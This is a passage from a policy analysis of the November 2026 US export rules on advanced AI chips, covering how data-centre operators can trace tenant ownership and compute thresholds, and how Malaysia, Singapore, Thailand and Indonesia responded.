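Anyone can buy an extract from Singapore's company register, and in the example the extract would name the holding company as the tenant's shareholder. Singapore also keeps a register of the people and companies that control each firm, but only public authorities can search it. In the British Virgin Islands, the public can't freely look up a company's shareholders. A private operator therefore has to ask the tenant who owns the holding company, while a regulator can use its legal powers or ask a foreign counterpart.

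The operator should ask for an ownership chart that goes up to the top, with percentages, and a certified register extract for each company on it. The top company's audited accounts usually list its main subsidiaries, so the operator can check the chart against them. The operator also needs to know where the senior managers work, since a registered address may be only a lawyer's office.

Tracing ownership through layers of companies is slow because each company may be in a different country, with its own language, fees and secrecy rules. The number of owners also grows quickly. If a tenant has two shareholders, each of those has two, and each of those has two more, the checker has 14 owners to identify. A sale at the top can change the ultimate owner of every company below it without anyone filing a document in Singapore.

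When tracing fails, the ownership chart usually ends too early, at a trust or at a firm that holds shares for clients it won't name. Other signs are percentages that don't add up to 100 and a majority owner who bought in last month. The operator shouldn't count the check as passed when an owner is missing, because the November rule doesn't excuse a company for failing to ask.

### Headquarters and percentage tests

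The rules on advanced chips depend on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) describes a separate US rule, the affiliates rule, which is based on ownership. It automatically extends Entity List restrictions to any company in which one or more listed firms own a combined 50% or more, directly or indirectly.

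The two tests can give opposite answers. In the table, "listed" means on the Entity List.

| Company taking delivery of advanced chips | Headquarters test | 50% test, when in force |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian subsidiary, wholly owned by an unlisted company in Shenzhen | Covered | Not covered |
| Malaysian subsidiary, wholly owned by a listed Malaysian company | Not covered | Covered |
| Run from Singapore; two listed Chinese firms own 30% and 25% | Unclear | Covered, because the total is 55% |
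| Run from Singapore; one listed Chinese firm owns 40% and appoints the board | Unclear | Not covered |

A percentage test is easier to apply than a headquarters test once the checker has the share registers, but it is also easier to avoid, since an owner can sell down to 49%. With a headquarters test, people can disagree about where a company's headquarters are, or whether a company with scattered shareholders has a parent at all. They might disagree about DayOne, for example, which a Chinese company spun off with headquarters in Singapore.

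The affiliates rule is not currently in force. BIS published it on 30 September 2025 and suspended it that November until 10 November 2026, when it was due to return automatically. Days before that date, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the US-China truce, so the rule's return may depend more on trade talks than on events in Southeast Asia.

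In November, BIS added the Megaspeed companies to the Entity List by name. While the affiliates rule is suspended, the listing would not automatically cover a new Megaspeed subsidiary in Malaysia. It would once the rule returned, but an operator who screens customers only against the published names would still miss the subsidiary.

### Who receives the computing power

The remote-access rule covers indirect access, so the operator also has to identify the tenant's customers. Whoever runs the cloud software usually has this information. In a colocation data center that is the tenant, who can see accounts, jobs and bills, while the operator can see only the racks, cables and electricity use.

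A colocation operator can get some of this information through its contract, by requiring the tenant to name every customer that uses more than a set number of chips and to impose the same duty on resellers. For each large customer, the operator should ask who pays, who administers the account and what the computing is for. Login locations are poor evidence of who the customer is, because they are easy to disguise and engineers who log in from Singapore may work for a company headquartered in Beijing.

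This check is most likely to fail when one user is behind several accounts. Those accounts may have the same payer, share stored data, or start and stop work together. A tenant that claims to serve hundreds of small businesses is also suspicious if all its chips work on a single job for three weeks.

Purpose is harder to establish, and it matters because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems. Software can classify what servers are doing from their power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that such classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model in cooperative settings. Nobody has systematically tested them against users who disguise their work. A classifier that separates training from other computing also can't tell an exempt tenant from one building a language model, because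 training a recommender system is AI training too.

### Adding up the computing power

To calculate the total, the operator multiplies the number of each type of chip by its TPP and adds the results. For an H100, the unrounded TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

| Site | H100s | Aggregate TPP | Share of the 12,000,000 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 500 | 7,916,000 | 66% |
| Second | 300 | 4,749,600 | 40% |
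| Both, if linked | 800 | 12,665,600 | 106% |

The Singapore tenant therefore exceeds the threshold only if the two sites are linked. It could also drop below the threshold by giving up 43 chips, since 757 H100s come to just under 12 million. An operator should expect some tenants to stay slightly below the threshold and check those tenants more often.

Newer chips reach the threshold in much smaller numbers. These figures use Nvidia's approximate published speeds.

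| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 servers of eight chips |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 servers of eight chips |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 201 | Three racks of 72 chips |

If the Singapore tenant had B200s, its 500 chips at the first site would alone supply 18 million, which is above the threshold, so the link would no longer matter. The 6,000 GB300s that Nscale is to provide to Tencent in Indonesia would supply about 360 million, thirty times the threshold.

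Two mistakes are easy to make when reading a chip's TPP from a data sheet. The first is to use the speed "with sparsity", which manufacturers often advertise. Sparsity is a shortcut that skips zeros and doubles the figure, and the US definition uses the speed without it. The second is to use the wrong bit length. When a chip's TPP varies with bit length, the highest one counts, which for the GB300 is the 4-bit figure. An operator who used the 16-bit figure of about 40,000 instead could host 300 chips and believe it was at the limit when it was 50% over.

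Network engineers would need to judge whether sites are linked. Morrison Foerster include digital links in the definition, so the buildings don't have to be next to each other. But nearly every data centre is on the internet, so an ordinary connection presumably isn't enough. The operator should ask whether the tenant can run one job across both sites, whether the sites share storage, and whether one scheduling system assigns work to both. It could answer most of these questions from a network diagram and a list of dedicated fibre lines.

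The tenant could also rent the 500 chips from the operator and the 300 from a competitor, then link them itself. Each operator would see a customer safely below the threshold. The operators can ask the tenant to declare what it rents elsewhere, but only a regulator who collects figures from both could check the answer.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also not made clear whether unrelated Chinese tenants count together toward the threshold. Its explanation of the rule refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to power for "companies". Two tenants with 400 H100s each would exceed the threshold only if they were counted together. Until BIS settles the point, the cautious course is to add them up. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies address both the threshold and the method of aggregation in their comments on the rule.

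### When to check again

A check covers only the day it is made, and a later change of use can bring a data centre under the rule. BIS requires the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer to get a licence, so an operator can't rely on the company that exported the servers to do it.

Changes of shareholder, new subtenants and extra chips are obvious reasons to repeat the checks, but other changes are easier to miss. If the Singapore tenant replaced its 500 H100s with 500 B200s, the first site would go from 66% to 150% of the threshold. A new fibre line between the sites could have a similar effect without any new chips. A tenant could also switch from ranking videos to training language models, and so lose its exemption, without telling anyone.

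Contracts should require notice before such changes, because a company register may record a sale weeks later or not at all. An operator can also set an alert below the legal threshold. An alert set at 75% of that threshold would trigger at the 569th H100, leaving time to apply for a licence before the tenant expanded further.

Operators that sell used chips need to run the full set of checks on the buyer. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. An operator rushing to avoid one licence requirement could easily breach another by selling to a trader it hasn't investigated.

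If a repeat check shows that an earlier delivery needed a licence, the operator has to decide whether to tell US authorities. Greenberg Traurig notes that the May 2026 guidance pointed companies to BIS's voluntary disclosure procedure, and reads this as a possible sign of closer enforcement.

### What trade statistics reveal

When many companies fail to trace their buyers, the effect can show up in national trade figures. Nanos and colleagues found that China reports importing 75 times more server value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending to China, mainly because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sent them. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China therefore appears in China's figures as Taiwanese.

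That alone doesn't show smuggling, since the customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. Nanos and colleagues therefore use price to tell the servers apart. Shipments linked to Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, far too much for an ordinary server. They estimate the value visible in public statistics at $11 billion or more in 2026, and conclude from public and private data that over 1,500 MW of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China.

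At about 800 H100s per megawatt, 1,500 MW corresponds to some 1.2 million chips, close to the Institute for Progress's estimate of about a million smuggled H100 equivalents. The agreement is encouraging, though the two estimates may share some sources. Nanos and colleagues go too far in calling the public statistics "infallible". BIS has considered licences for some H200-class sales to China since January 2026, so some expensive servers may have arrived legally. Trade figures give a customs service good reason to investigate, but it can't tell from them which buyer lied.

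### Paper, inspections, usage records and hardware

No single method covers every link in the chain.

| Method | What it can establish | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper checks | Declared owners, customers and purposes | Low for a simple company; rises with each layer | Usable now by single operators; little coordination between them |
| Site inspections | Which chips are present and how they are connected | Days of skilled staff time per visit | Usable now |
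| Usage reporting | How many chips an account used, and for how long | Low for cloud companies; higher for colocation | Billing and power records usable now; detection of disguised work isn't |
| Verification built into hardware | How much computing a chip has done, and possibly where it is | High for chip designers; small per chip | Years away for tamper-resistant meters |

In the Singapore tenant's case, checking documents would reveal the Chinese parent if the documents were truthful. An inspector could count 800 chips and find the line between the sites, but could not identify the parent by looking at a server. Billing records could show that one account used both sites. Together, these three checks would settle the case using methods already available in November 2026.

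Usage reporting is cheaper than it sounds because cloud companies already record chip types, chip-hours, network layout and power for billing and fraud detection. The main limitation, according to Ansari, is that each company's records cover only its own machines. Power meters provide a rough check. The Singapore tenant's chips would draw about 1 MW, so a tenant that declared 100 chips but drew that much power would need to explain the discrepancy. But power use can't distinguish AI from climate simulation or financial modelling, and no published study gives the rate of false alarms. Power checks can also miss significant AI work. Training BLOOM, an open language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of only 150 kilowatts.

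The most ambitious proposals build verification into the hardware. One design puts thousands of small security circuits on each chip, which count down an allowance of computing and stop the chip when it runs out. 10,000 circuits of up to 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Another design seals the AI chip in a case with a separate guard processor. This is easier to protect, but its security depends entirely on that one processor, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down. The cheapest option is to use the counters that H100s already contain. These are meant for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest choice against someone determined to cheat.

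Ansari cites an estimate that full on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Even if work had begun in April 2026, when the paper appeared, metering would not be widespread until late 2031 at the earliest, and none of the chips now in Johor would have it. Hardware could eventually replace much of the counting and inspecting, but an official would still have to read the share register, because even a perfect meter would not show who owned the tenant.

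### Confidentiality and the burden on small operators

Data centre tenants have good reasons to object to sharing this information. Their customer lists are commercially valuable, and competitors can use the size and timing of a training run to work out when a new model is due. An operator known for asking intrusive questions may lose business to one across the border.

But most of the checks don't require anyone to see a customer's data. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for cloud companies to track each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approaches a threshold, without looking at data or code. The US threshold measures the computing power supplied at one time, so an operator would count chips instead of hours, but it wouldn't need to see data or code either. A tenant that won't show the operator its customer list could show it to an outside auditor, who would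 report only whether any Chinese-owned customer was over the limit.

This reply doesn't work for the recommender exemption, because someone has to know what the chips are being used for. A customer who values secrecy more than the exemption can apply for a licence instead, though they will have to answer questions in the application too, and BIS may refuse it.

Small operators have a stronger complaint, because tracing an owner costs about the same however much the tenant rents. Suppose each check costs $20,000 in fees and staff time, and an H100 rents for $2 an hour. A tenant with 800 chips pays about $14 million a year, so the check costs 0.14% of the first year's revenue. A tenant with 20 chips pays about $350,000, so the check costs nearly 6%.

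Official estimates of the burden leave out most of the work of tracing ownership. BIS estimated that suspending the affiliates rule would avoid 245 licence applications over a year, and it allows 29.7 minutes for each. That comes to about 121 hours for all the companies affected, which may be a fair estimate for submitting forms but can't include much research into who owns whom.

The 12 million TPP threshold gives small operators some relief. A single unlinked site with 700 H100s can't exceed it whoever rents the chips, so its owner doesn't need to trace every cloud customer for the remote-access rule. The owner would still have to check ownership before transferring chips to another company. The relief is shrinking, since three racks of GB300s already exceed the threshold.

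Operators could also match the effort to the risk, with a quick check for a tenant renting 20 chips and full tracing for one renting more than, say, a quarter of the threshold. They would need to group tenants with the same payer or parent before applying the limit, so that a large customer couldn't avoid it by splitting into many small ones.

Governments can reduce the cost further by doing some of the work once for everyone. Singapore's authorities can already search the register of controllers, which private operators can't, so they could confirm a tenant's parent company without publishing the whole ownership chart. Similarly, BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created an advance approval for data centres in certain countries, intended to make later shipments quicker and more reliable. This approval replaces many separate checks with one thorough review. It probably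 suits large operators best, because a company with one small data hall has few later shipments over which to spread the cost.

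## Choosing a response: what Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia did

A government that hosts advanced AI chips can respond to the US rules in roughly seven ways. It can wait, advise its companies, prosecute offenders under existing law, require permits, regulate data centres directly, negotiate access with Washington, or try to depend less on American technology. Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia each combined some of these. All four made announcements within two weeks of the November 2026 rule, but few of the announcements gave companies a reason to change what they were doing.

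### The choices and what they cost

The table compares the responses by what each would do to the tenant from the earlier example, a Singapore company with a Chinese parent that rents 800 H100s at two linked sites in Johor.

| Response | Main cost | Capacity it needs | Effect on the Johor tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Lost time; the risk of seeming to tolerate evasion | Almost none | None beyond that of US law |
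| Advise companies | Little money; confusion if the advice is vague | A list of operators and staff to answer questions | Depends on whether the operator decides to ask who owns it |
| Prosecute under existing law | Years of police and court time; bad publicity | Investigators, prosecutors and evidence, often from abroad | None, unless somebody lied |
| Require export permits | Paperwork and slower shipments for honest traders | Licensing officers, customs checks and a clear legal basis | None while the chips stay in Johor |
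| Regulate data centres | A burden on operators; some tenants leave | A new law, inspectors and tenant records | It would have to name its parent or leave |
| Negotiate access | Concessions to the United States | Officials who know the rules and can keep promises | Little, since the talks aim to help other companies |
| Depend less on US technology | Heavy spending, usually for weaker chips | Engineers, electricity and money for many years | It might move to Chinese chips |

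Waiting takes the least effort, and before November 2026 it was often sensible. The United States abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule two days before companies had to comply with most of it, so a government that had built a permit system around that rule would have wasted that work. The November rule is interim, and BIS may still amend it. But data centres with large Chinese customers need their licences by 17 February 2027, and American officials may decide that an inactive government is tolerating evasion.

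A ministry's advice relies on penalties imposed by others. An operator that ignores the advice may face no local fine, but it could lose its supply of Nvidia chips. Advice therefore works best on companies that want to keep buying American hardware and don't know what to check. It does very little to deter a trader who has already decided to break the rules.

Customs officers enforce export permits at the border, while a data-centre regulator needs tenant records and inspectors who can enter the buildings, perhaps 18 of them for Malaysia's 117 projects on the earlier estimate. Regulation is the only choice in the table that would force the Johor tenant to name its parent company to the host government. But a legislature that started work in December would be unlikely to have a law in force by the February deadline.

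Negotiation puts no duty on companies. But if the United States issued licences faster to data centres that met an agreed standard, operators would have a commercial reason to check their tenants.

### Malaysia: a permit, then questions about data centres

Malaysia is the only one of the four with an export permit aimed at AI chips. The permit took effect on 14 July 2025, less than two weeks after Bloomberg reported that the US Commerce Department had drafted chip restrictions on Malaysia and Thailand. The Star's *Chipping away at DC confidence* presents the permit as a quick attempt to limit the damage from that draft rule.

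The ministry based the permit on the catch-all clause of the Strategic Trade Act, which requires 30 days' notice and may not clearly cover chips for commercial AI. If the legal basis holds, a company planning to send servers openly from Johor to Shenzhen would have to tell the government a month ahead, and customs officers would have grounds under Malaysian law to stop a shipment without a permit. Smugglers wouldn't apply for one, so the effect on smuggling depends on whether officers can find and recognise the servers.

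There is little evidence of how well this has worked. Sixteen months after the permit began, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Malaysia had not yet received evidence that data-centre tenants had re-exported chips in violation of US rules. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) quotes him asking for names and shipping manifests: "We cannot simply accuse." The lack of evidence could mean that the permit deterred re-exports or that nobody looked for them. Twelve days later, the manufacturer Gigabyte said that a server found in Shanghai had first gone to Malaysia, though it may have left before the permit began in July 2025.

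The law firm Baker Botts expected the permit to strengthen Malaysia's position as a trusted hub, but Malaysia was still on the list of five countries in November 2026. The Commerce Department never issued the restrictions it had drafted in 2025. The permit was probably not the main reason for that delay, because the department didn't issue them for Thailand either, and Thailand had no comparable permit.

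#### Chips that stay in the country

The larger weakness is that the permit doesn't apply to chips that stay in Malaysia, such as those the Chinese engineers with hard drives used. In a more recent case, the New York Times reported that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data centre belonging to the Malaysian company YTL (cited in Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). If that is right, the chips could have served Alibaba for years without anyone needing an export permit.

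Malaysia also signed a trade agreement with the United States in October 2025 that included commitments on export controls. Those commitments would affect data centre operators only once Malaysia had turned them into domestic rules, because an agreement between governments does not by itself let officials demand a tenant list from an operator.

On 12 November 2026, four days before the US announcement, Johari said the government was considering a law to monitor data centres' operations and use of advanced chips. Companies applying to build a data centre would have to disclose its operator, its location and the number of graphics processors they were bringing in, according to AsiaOne.

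Those details would give Malaysia part of the import record it lacks. They would not show who uses the chips unless the law also required disclosure of tenants and their customers. In the Speedmatrix case, officials would have learned that a Megaspeed company had Nvidia chips in Johor, but nothing about Alibaba. A duty that applied only to applicants would also miss data centres already running, where Chinese tenants are now.

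Johari said that restricted chips should come to Malaysia for domestic use and not for re-export. This leaves unclear whether a Beijing company training a model in Johor counts as domestic use because the chips are in Malaysia, or as foreign use because the customer is based in China. The US rule depends on where the customer has its headquarters, so a Malaysian law based on the location of the chips would permit most of what the United States wants to stop.

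#### Speedmatrix and the listed companies

At the same event, Johari said that the government did not plan to investigate Speedmatrix. He said he could not see which law to use if the company had bought the processors for its own data centres. He was probably right about the strategic trade law. But if anyone had lied to a supplier about who would use the servers, Malaysia could have considered its ordinary law on cheating, much as Singapore used its fraud law.

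By 18 November Malaysia was investigating Speedmatrix after all. In those six days the United States had announced its rule, while Malaysia's parliament had not changed the law. If the investigation leads to charges, it could matter more than the permit, because charges would show other operators that existing law applies to them.

Also on 18 November, Johari told operators to comply with the US rules while he was still asking the US embassy and trade officials how the rules affected licences and data-centre services to third parties, according to Malaysiakini. The 90 days for existing arrangements began the next day, so an operator that waited for the ministry's promised notice would have had less time to apply.

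The clearest instruction came on 24 November, when the trade ministry asked the Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA) to tell operators not to rent space to or serve the seven companies that BIS had listed the day before. This goes further than the Entity List, which restricts the supply of controlled goods and does not obviously cover leasing floor space.

It is unclear whether the instruction is binding. Malaysiakini's *Mida orders data centre operators to block seven US-blacklisted entities* (2026) describes it as an order, but CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) describes it as advice. Hürriyet Daily News' *Malaysia advises data centers to cut links with US blacklisted firms* says Malaysia "urged" operators to act. Mustaffa reports that the ministry promised action against anyone who broke the law, but the ministry didn't name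 a law that an operator would break by keeping one of the seven entities as a tenant.

MIDA has some influence because it handles investment approvals and incentives that a growing operator will want. Most operators would probably drop a tenant named in the instruction, even without a binding order. But the instruction names only seven companies, and their owners can set up new ones.

Mustaffa names three firms listed in Malaysia: MSFusion, Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International. Hürriyet Daily News counts only two local firms, perhaps because "PT" is the Indonesian abbreviation for a limited company. An operator that screened its customers by country could easily miss PT Megaspeed.

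### Singapore: punishing lies and asking for "trusted access"

Singapore says it doesn't enforce other countries' export controls but won't let companies use Singapore to get around them. This position has barely changed since its first arrests in February 2025. Two ministries repeated it on 17 November 2026, hours after the US announcement, in a statement quoted in AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026).

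Singapore reconciles the two halves of this position by prosecuting lies. American suppliers ask Singapore buyers who will use the servers because the answer matters under US law. A false answer can be fraud under Singapore law, even if the buyer needed no Singaporean permit to send the servers abroad.

Fraud prosecutions give executives a strong reason not to lie, because the accused are individuals who face prison and the loss of their property. They also require no new law, and the November rule may extend their reach. Suppliers now have to ask about remote users as well as owners, so a buyer who wants to hide a Chinese tenant has to lie in more of its answers. But fraud law does not apply to a buyer who tells the truth. Before November 2026, a Singapore company could tell its supplier that it would rent servers to Alibaba, and then do so, without breaking Singaporean or US law.

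Prosecution also depends on foreign evidence. To prove that a buyer deceived Supermicro, prosecutors need to know what Supermicro asked, what it was told and whether it believed the answer. Much of that information may be in the United States. Singapore's complaint about limited help from the US Justice Department and the FBI is therefore partly about its own cases. Ng (2026) reports the complaint in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*, though the Americans may see it differently. AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026) reports that the two governments have since agreed to keep communicating about the Megaspeed and Supermicro investigations.

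#### What Singapore wants from Washington

Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's sales in 2025, but only about 1% of the chips were used there. After the ASEAN summit in Manila, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said he expected some effect on the much larger trade in chips that go elsewhere, but thought Singapore could manage it. He was more concerned about chips that companies use in Singapore, and offered to help the US check them, Tham reports.

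This is a reasonable choice for an economy that wants to use AI and has little room for data centres, but it leaves a gap in enforcement. US officials can check the 1% by visiting buildings in Singapore. The other 21 percentage points include deals that Singapore companies arrange for buyers abroad, and Singapore's brokering rules barely cover AI servers.

On the same day, the digital minister, Josephine Teo, met Jeffrey Kessler, the US official who heads BIS. They agreed to follow up on practical arrangements for continued "trusted access" to advanced American technology. Garekar describes the rule's effect in Singapore as a "two-tier operating environment", in which American cloud companies are exempt and everyone else needs a licence. The talks are meant to help the companies that need one.

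On 27 November the deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said that the government had not confirmed whether Nvidia had stopped server shipments.

American officials responded warmly. "We want Singapore to shape the standard for trusted AI data centres," said Jacob Helberg, the State Department's top economic official, at a briefing on 1 December (AsiaOne, *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres*, 2026). His praise may help Singapore's reputation, but BIS, which issues the licences, is part of the Commerce Department.

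By early December, "trusted access" had no published conditions, and operators could not apply for it. It could become Singapore's most effective measure if the two governments agreed on a standard that included tenant checks and brought operators quicker licences. Operators would then have a reason to trace their customers other than fear of prosecution. If the arrangement covers only a few large companies, it will do more to secure Singapore's chip supply than to prevent diversion.

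### Thailand: reassurance

Thailand's response is the least documented of the four. Its government declined to comment on the OBON story in May 2026, and the Thai officials quoted that November mentioned no measures taken since. This is only weak evidence that the government had done nothing, because an investigation could be confidential.

On 18 November the head of Thailand's Board of Investment, Narit Therdsteerasukdi, said the US measure was unlikely to affect the country. Bangkokbiznews' *‘BOI’ มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย ชี้อนุมัติโครงการคุณภาพ* (2026) reports his reasons, which were that Thailand's main regional competitors faced the same rule, that the projects the board had approved were honest, and that most large digital investors were American firms such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. He also thought the extra reporting would make the industry more credible.

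His argument holds for the American companies, which don't need the country licence and only have to make sure that someone files reports, but not for a Thai operator, which needs a licence even if all its customers are Thai. He also ignores the Chinese owners and tenants behind more than 45% of Thailand's data-centre capacity.

According to a headline linked by Bangkokbiznews, Thailand's commerce minister was assessing the impact and considered imports from the United States still small. An English headline in The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) gives a chip import share of 0.7%. If that figure counts only chips shipped from the United States, it is a poor measure of Thailand's exposure, because the US rules also cover Nvidia's chips from Taiwan.

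Others were less confident. The Bank of Thailand expected the effect to be limited only if certain conditions held, according to *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs* (Thailand Business News, 2026). An industry source told The Nation Thailand that non-American operators could face slower purchases and higher costs for staff and systems to check customers. Restrictions on customers could also leave capacity unused, and projects that depended on Chinese tenants might have to change.

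On 4 December, Bangkokbiznews' *'TDRI' ชี้สหรัฐยกระดับคุมส่งออกชิป* (2026) reported a warning from the Thailand Development Research Institute, a policy institute, about THB750 billion of data-centre projects. The institute sorts the risk into three groups by dependence on the technology and closeness to Chinese companies. This is more useful than a national average because officials can use it to decide whom to contact first. The total should be read with caution because it is smaller than the THB842 billion reported for the TikTok project alone.

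None of these statements included a request to companies. Thailand has a fairly easy way to start, because data centres apply to the Board of Investment for tax incentives. The board could require applicants to disclose their tenants and the tenants' parent companies in order to receive those incentives. It would need staff to check the disclosures, but Thailand wouldn't have to extend an export law written for weapons of mass destruction.

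### Indonesia: advice to operators and talks

Indonesia was reviewing the effects of the rule by 19 November, according to CNA's *US AI chip export curbs* (2026). Its main response came on the 27th, when the communication and digital affairs minister, Meutya Hafid, announced three measures. The state news agency's report, Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026), describes them as follows:

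- The ministry would work with other ministries and agencies on a single national position.
- The government would continue to enforce existing rules and strengthen governance against the misuse of digital infrastructure. It urged operators to know who their customers were and what they used the computing for.
- Indonesia would talk to the United States about how the rule worked, so that companies which complied could keep getting the technology they needed.

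Hafid also tried to calm the industry. According to *AS Perketat Ekspor Chip AI ke Indonesia, Komdigi Siapkan Tiga Langkah* (Prayoga, 2026), she stressed that exports to Indonesia were still possible and that BIS would judge each application separately. Her ministry had not received official notice from the manufacturers that had reportedly stopped shipping.

She said that most AI services the public uses, including recommender systems, were outside the rule. That reassurance could mislead a chip buyer. BIS exempts recommender systems from the remote-access requirement, but an Indonesian online shop that buys advanced chips to run one still needs a licence, because it is an Indonesian company importing into Indonesia.

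The request to operators is the only part of the plan that could change what companies do. It covers the customer's identity and "workload", meaning the job the chips are doing. The American exemption depends on the workload, so an operator that followed the advice would collect the right information. But Hafid set no deadline, reporting duty or penalty. A colocation business would also need new contract terms before it could follow the advice on workloads.

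Indonesia could turn the advice into a rule by requiring operators to keep a dated record for every large customer and show it on request. It would first have to choose an agency to request the records, because its trade controls are spread across several ministries. The national position that Hafid promised could name that agency.

The talks had not produced anything definite by 1 December. Helberg said he looked forward to working with Singapore, Indonesia and other countries on secure exports, according to Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026). He gave no date or terms.

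### Speed and effect

The November announcements differ more in speed than in what they require.

| Announcement | Delay | Clear new legal duty on companies |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's joint ministry statement | 1 day after the US announcement | None |
| Malaysia's call to comply | 2 days | None |
| Thailand's reassurance to investors | 2 days | None |
| Malaysia's notice about seven companies | 1 day after the listing | Uncertain |
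| Indonesia's three measures | 11 days | None |

Indonesia was the slowest to respond, but its advice was more useful to operators than the quicker statements from Singapore and Thailand. Malaysia's notice was fast and specific, although it concerned only seven companies.

One could object that local duties are unnecessary, because a local fine might add very little to the pressure already on a big operator with American suppliers. An operator with a large Chinese tenant already needs an American licence and may lose its chip supply without one. Lenders and suppliers reacted to that threat within days, before any host government had passed a law.

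The objection is weaker for the companies most likely to cause trouble. A trader who already has the chips and never plans to buy more would lose little if supply were cut. A Chinese customer can also split its rental between two operators to stay below the threshold with each. Only the host government can require both operators to report, and by early December none of the four governments had clearly done so.

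### Depending less on American technology

The last option is to rely less on American chips. For a host country, this could mean inviting Chinese tenants to bring Chinese chips, or building computing capacity under national control. The industry source in The Nation Thailand expected that Chinese cloud companies in Thailand might turn to Chinese-developed alternatives. Thailand would then keep the tenants and their rent, but it might lose standing with Washington. In May 2025, after new BIS guidance, Malaysia had already distanced itself from a plan to use Huawei chips.

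The strongest recent argument for independence comes from a US restriction on AI models. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, that it needed licences to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. The reported reason was that the models were good at finding serious flaws in software. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts.

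Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this demonstrated a dependence that had been theoretical. A country that relies on foreign AI to defend its hospitals or power grid could lose access within days, even if it is an ally. But they doubt that most countries can solve the problem by training their own leading models. The cost of the most advanced models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind them. Smaller states can more realistically control where a model runs, what data it uses and who governs it.

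Losing access to new chips hurts a country more slowly than losing access to a hosted model, so its government has more time to negotiate. An American order can cut off a hosted model overnight, but a server in Johor keeps working after BIS refuses the next shipment, and its owner has a few years before the hardware is out of date.

The pair suggest keeping open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as a backup. A small deployment needs little hardware. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). If each takes up 4 bits, the model needs about 1,400 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, so three servers, or 24 chips, could hold it. A national service with many users would need far more, but a ministry could run a private copy on a very small share of the chips Johor already has.

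Countries that use open-weight models still depend on chips, however. An Indonesian company that bought those 24 H100s new would need an American licence. Woodward and Rogoyski also find this backup more exposed to politics than people assume, and a government that adopted a Chinese model to escape American pressure might come under more of it.

Documented moves by the four governments are modest. In June 2026 Indonesia's digital ministry submitted drafts of a national AI roadmap for 2026 to 2029 and of a regulation on AI ethics. The drafts sought investment in talent and infrastructure and came under pressure from American technology companies, according to *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch* (Juwita, 2026). In July an Indonesian deputy minister said the country was "nowhere" in the global AI supply chain. *Indonesia 'nowhere' in global AI supply chain, deputy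 minister says* (Juwita, 2026) also reports an official's complaint that other countries were weaponising technology chokepoints. The complaint came a month after the Anthropic directive but concerned hardware and computing infrastructure, so the directive may not have prompted it.

Indonesia's other approach is to avoid choosing between China and the United States. According to an Antara News headline, Airlangga Hartarto, a senior economic minister, sees room for both Chinese and American AI initiatives. This approach keeps more suppliers available, but it doesn't help an operator whose customers want Nvidia chips.

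Singapore has moved closer to American companies. OpenAI started an applied AI lab there in May 2026. In October, four months after it had to withdraw its models worldwide, Anthropic opened a Singapore office and signed a memorandum with the government on technical exchanges about AI safety and security.

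## Testing why countries responded differently

Malaysia introduced a permit, Singapore prosecuted people for lying, Indonesia advised its operators and Thailand reassured its investors. Gerald Mako writes in a Fulcrum commentary that countries in the region responded "differently depending on their exposure and regulatory capacity". Regulatory capacity fits the four responses better than exposure or reputation does, but the fit depends heavily on how one classifies Thailand. Exposure is hard to test because it can push a government toward or away from stricter controls.

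### How to test an explanation on few cases

With four countries, there are more possible causes than cases, so an analyst can make almost any explanation fit afterwards. To guard against this, the analyst can write down what each explanation predicts, and what would count against it, before looking at what the governments did.

Comparing countries that are alike in most respects also helps. If two countries share a supposed cause but behave differently, that cause can't be the whole explanation. Malaysia and Thailand are the best pair for this comparison.

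Timing can rule out an explanation but rarely proves one. Malaysia's export permit came less than two weeks after American pressure, so the pressure could have caused it. A cabinet paper giving the government's reasons would be much better evidence, but Malaysia hasn't published one.

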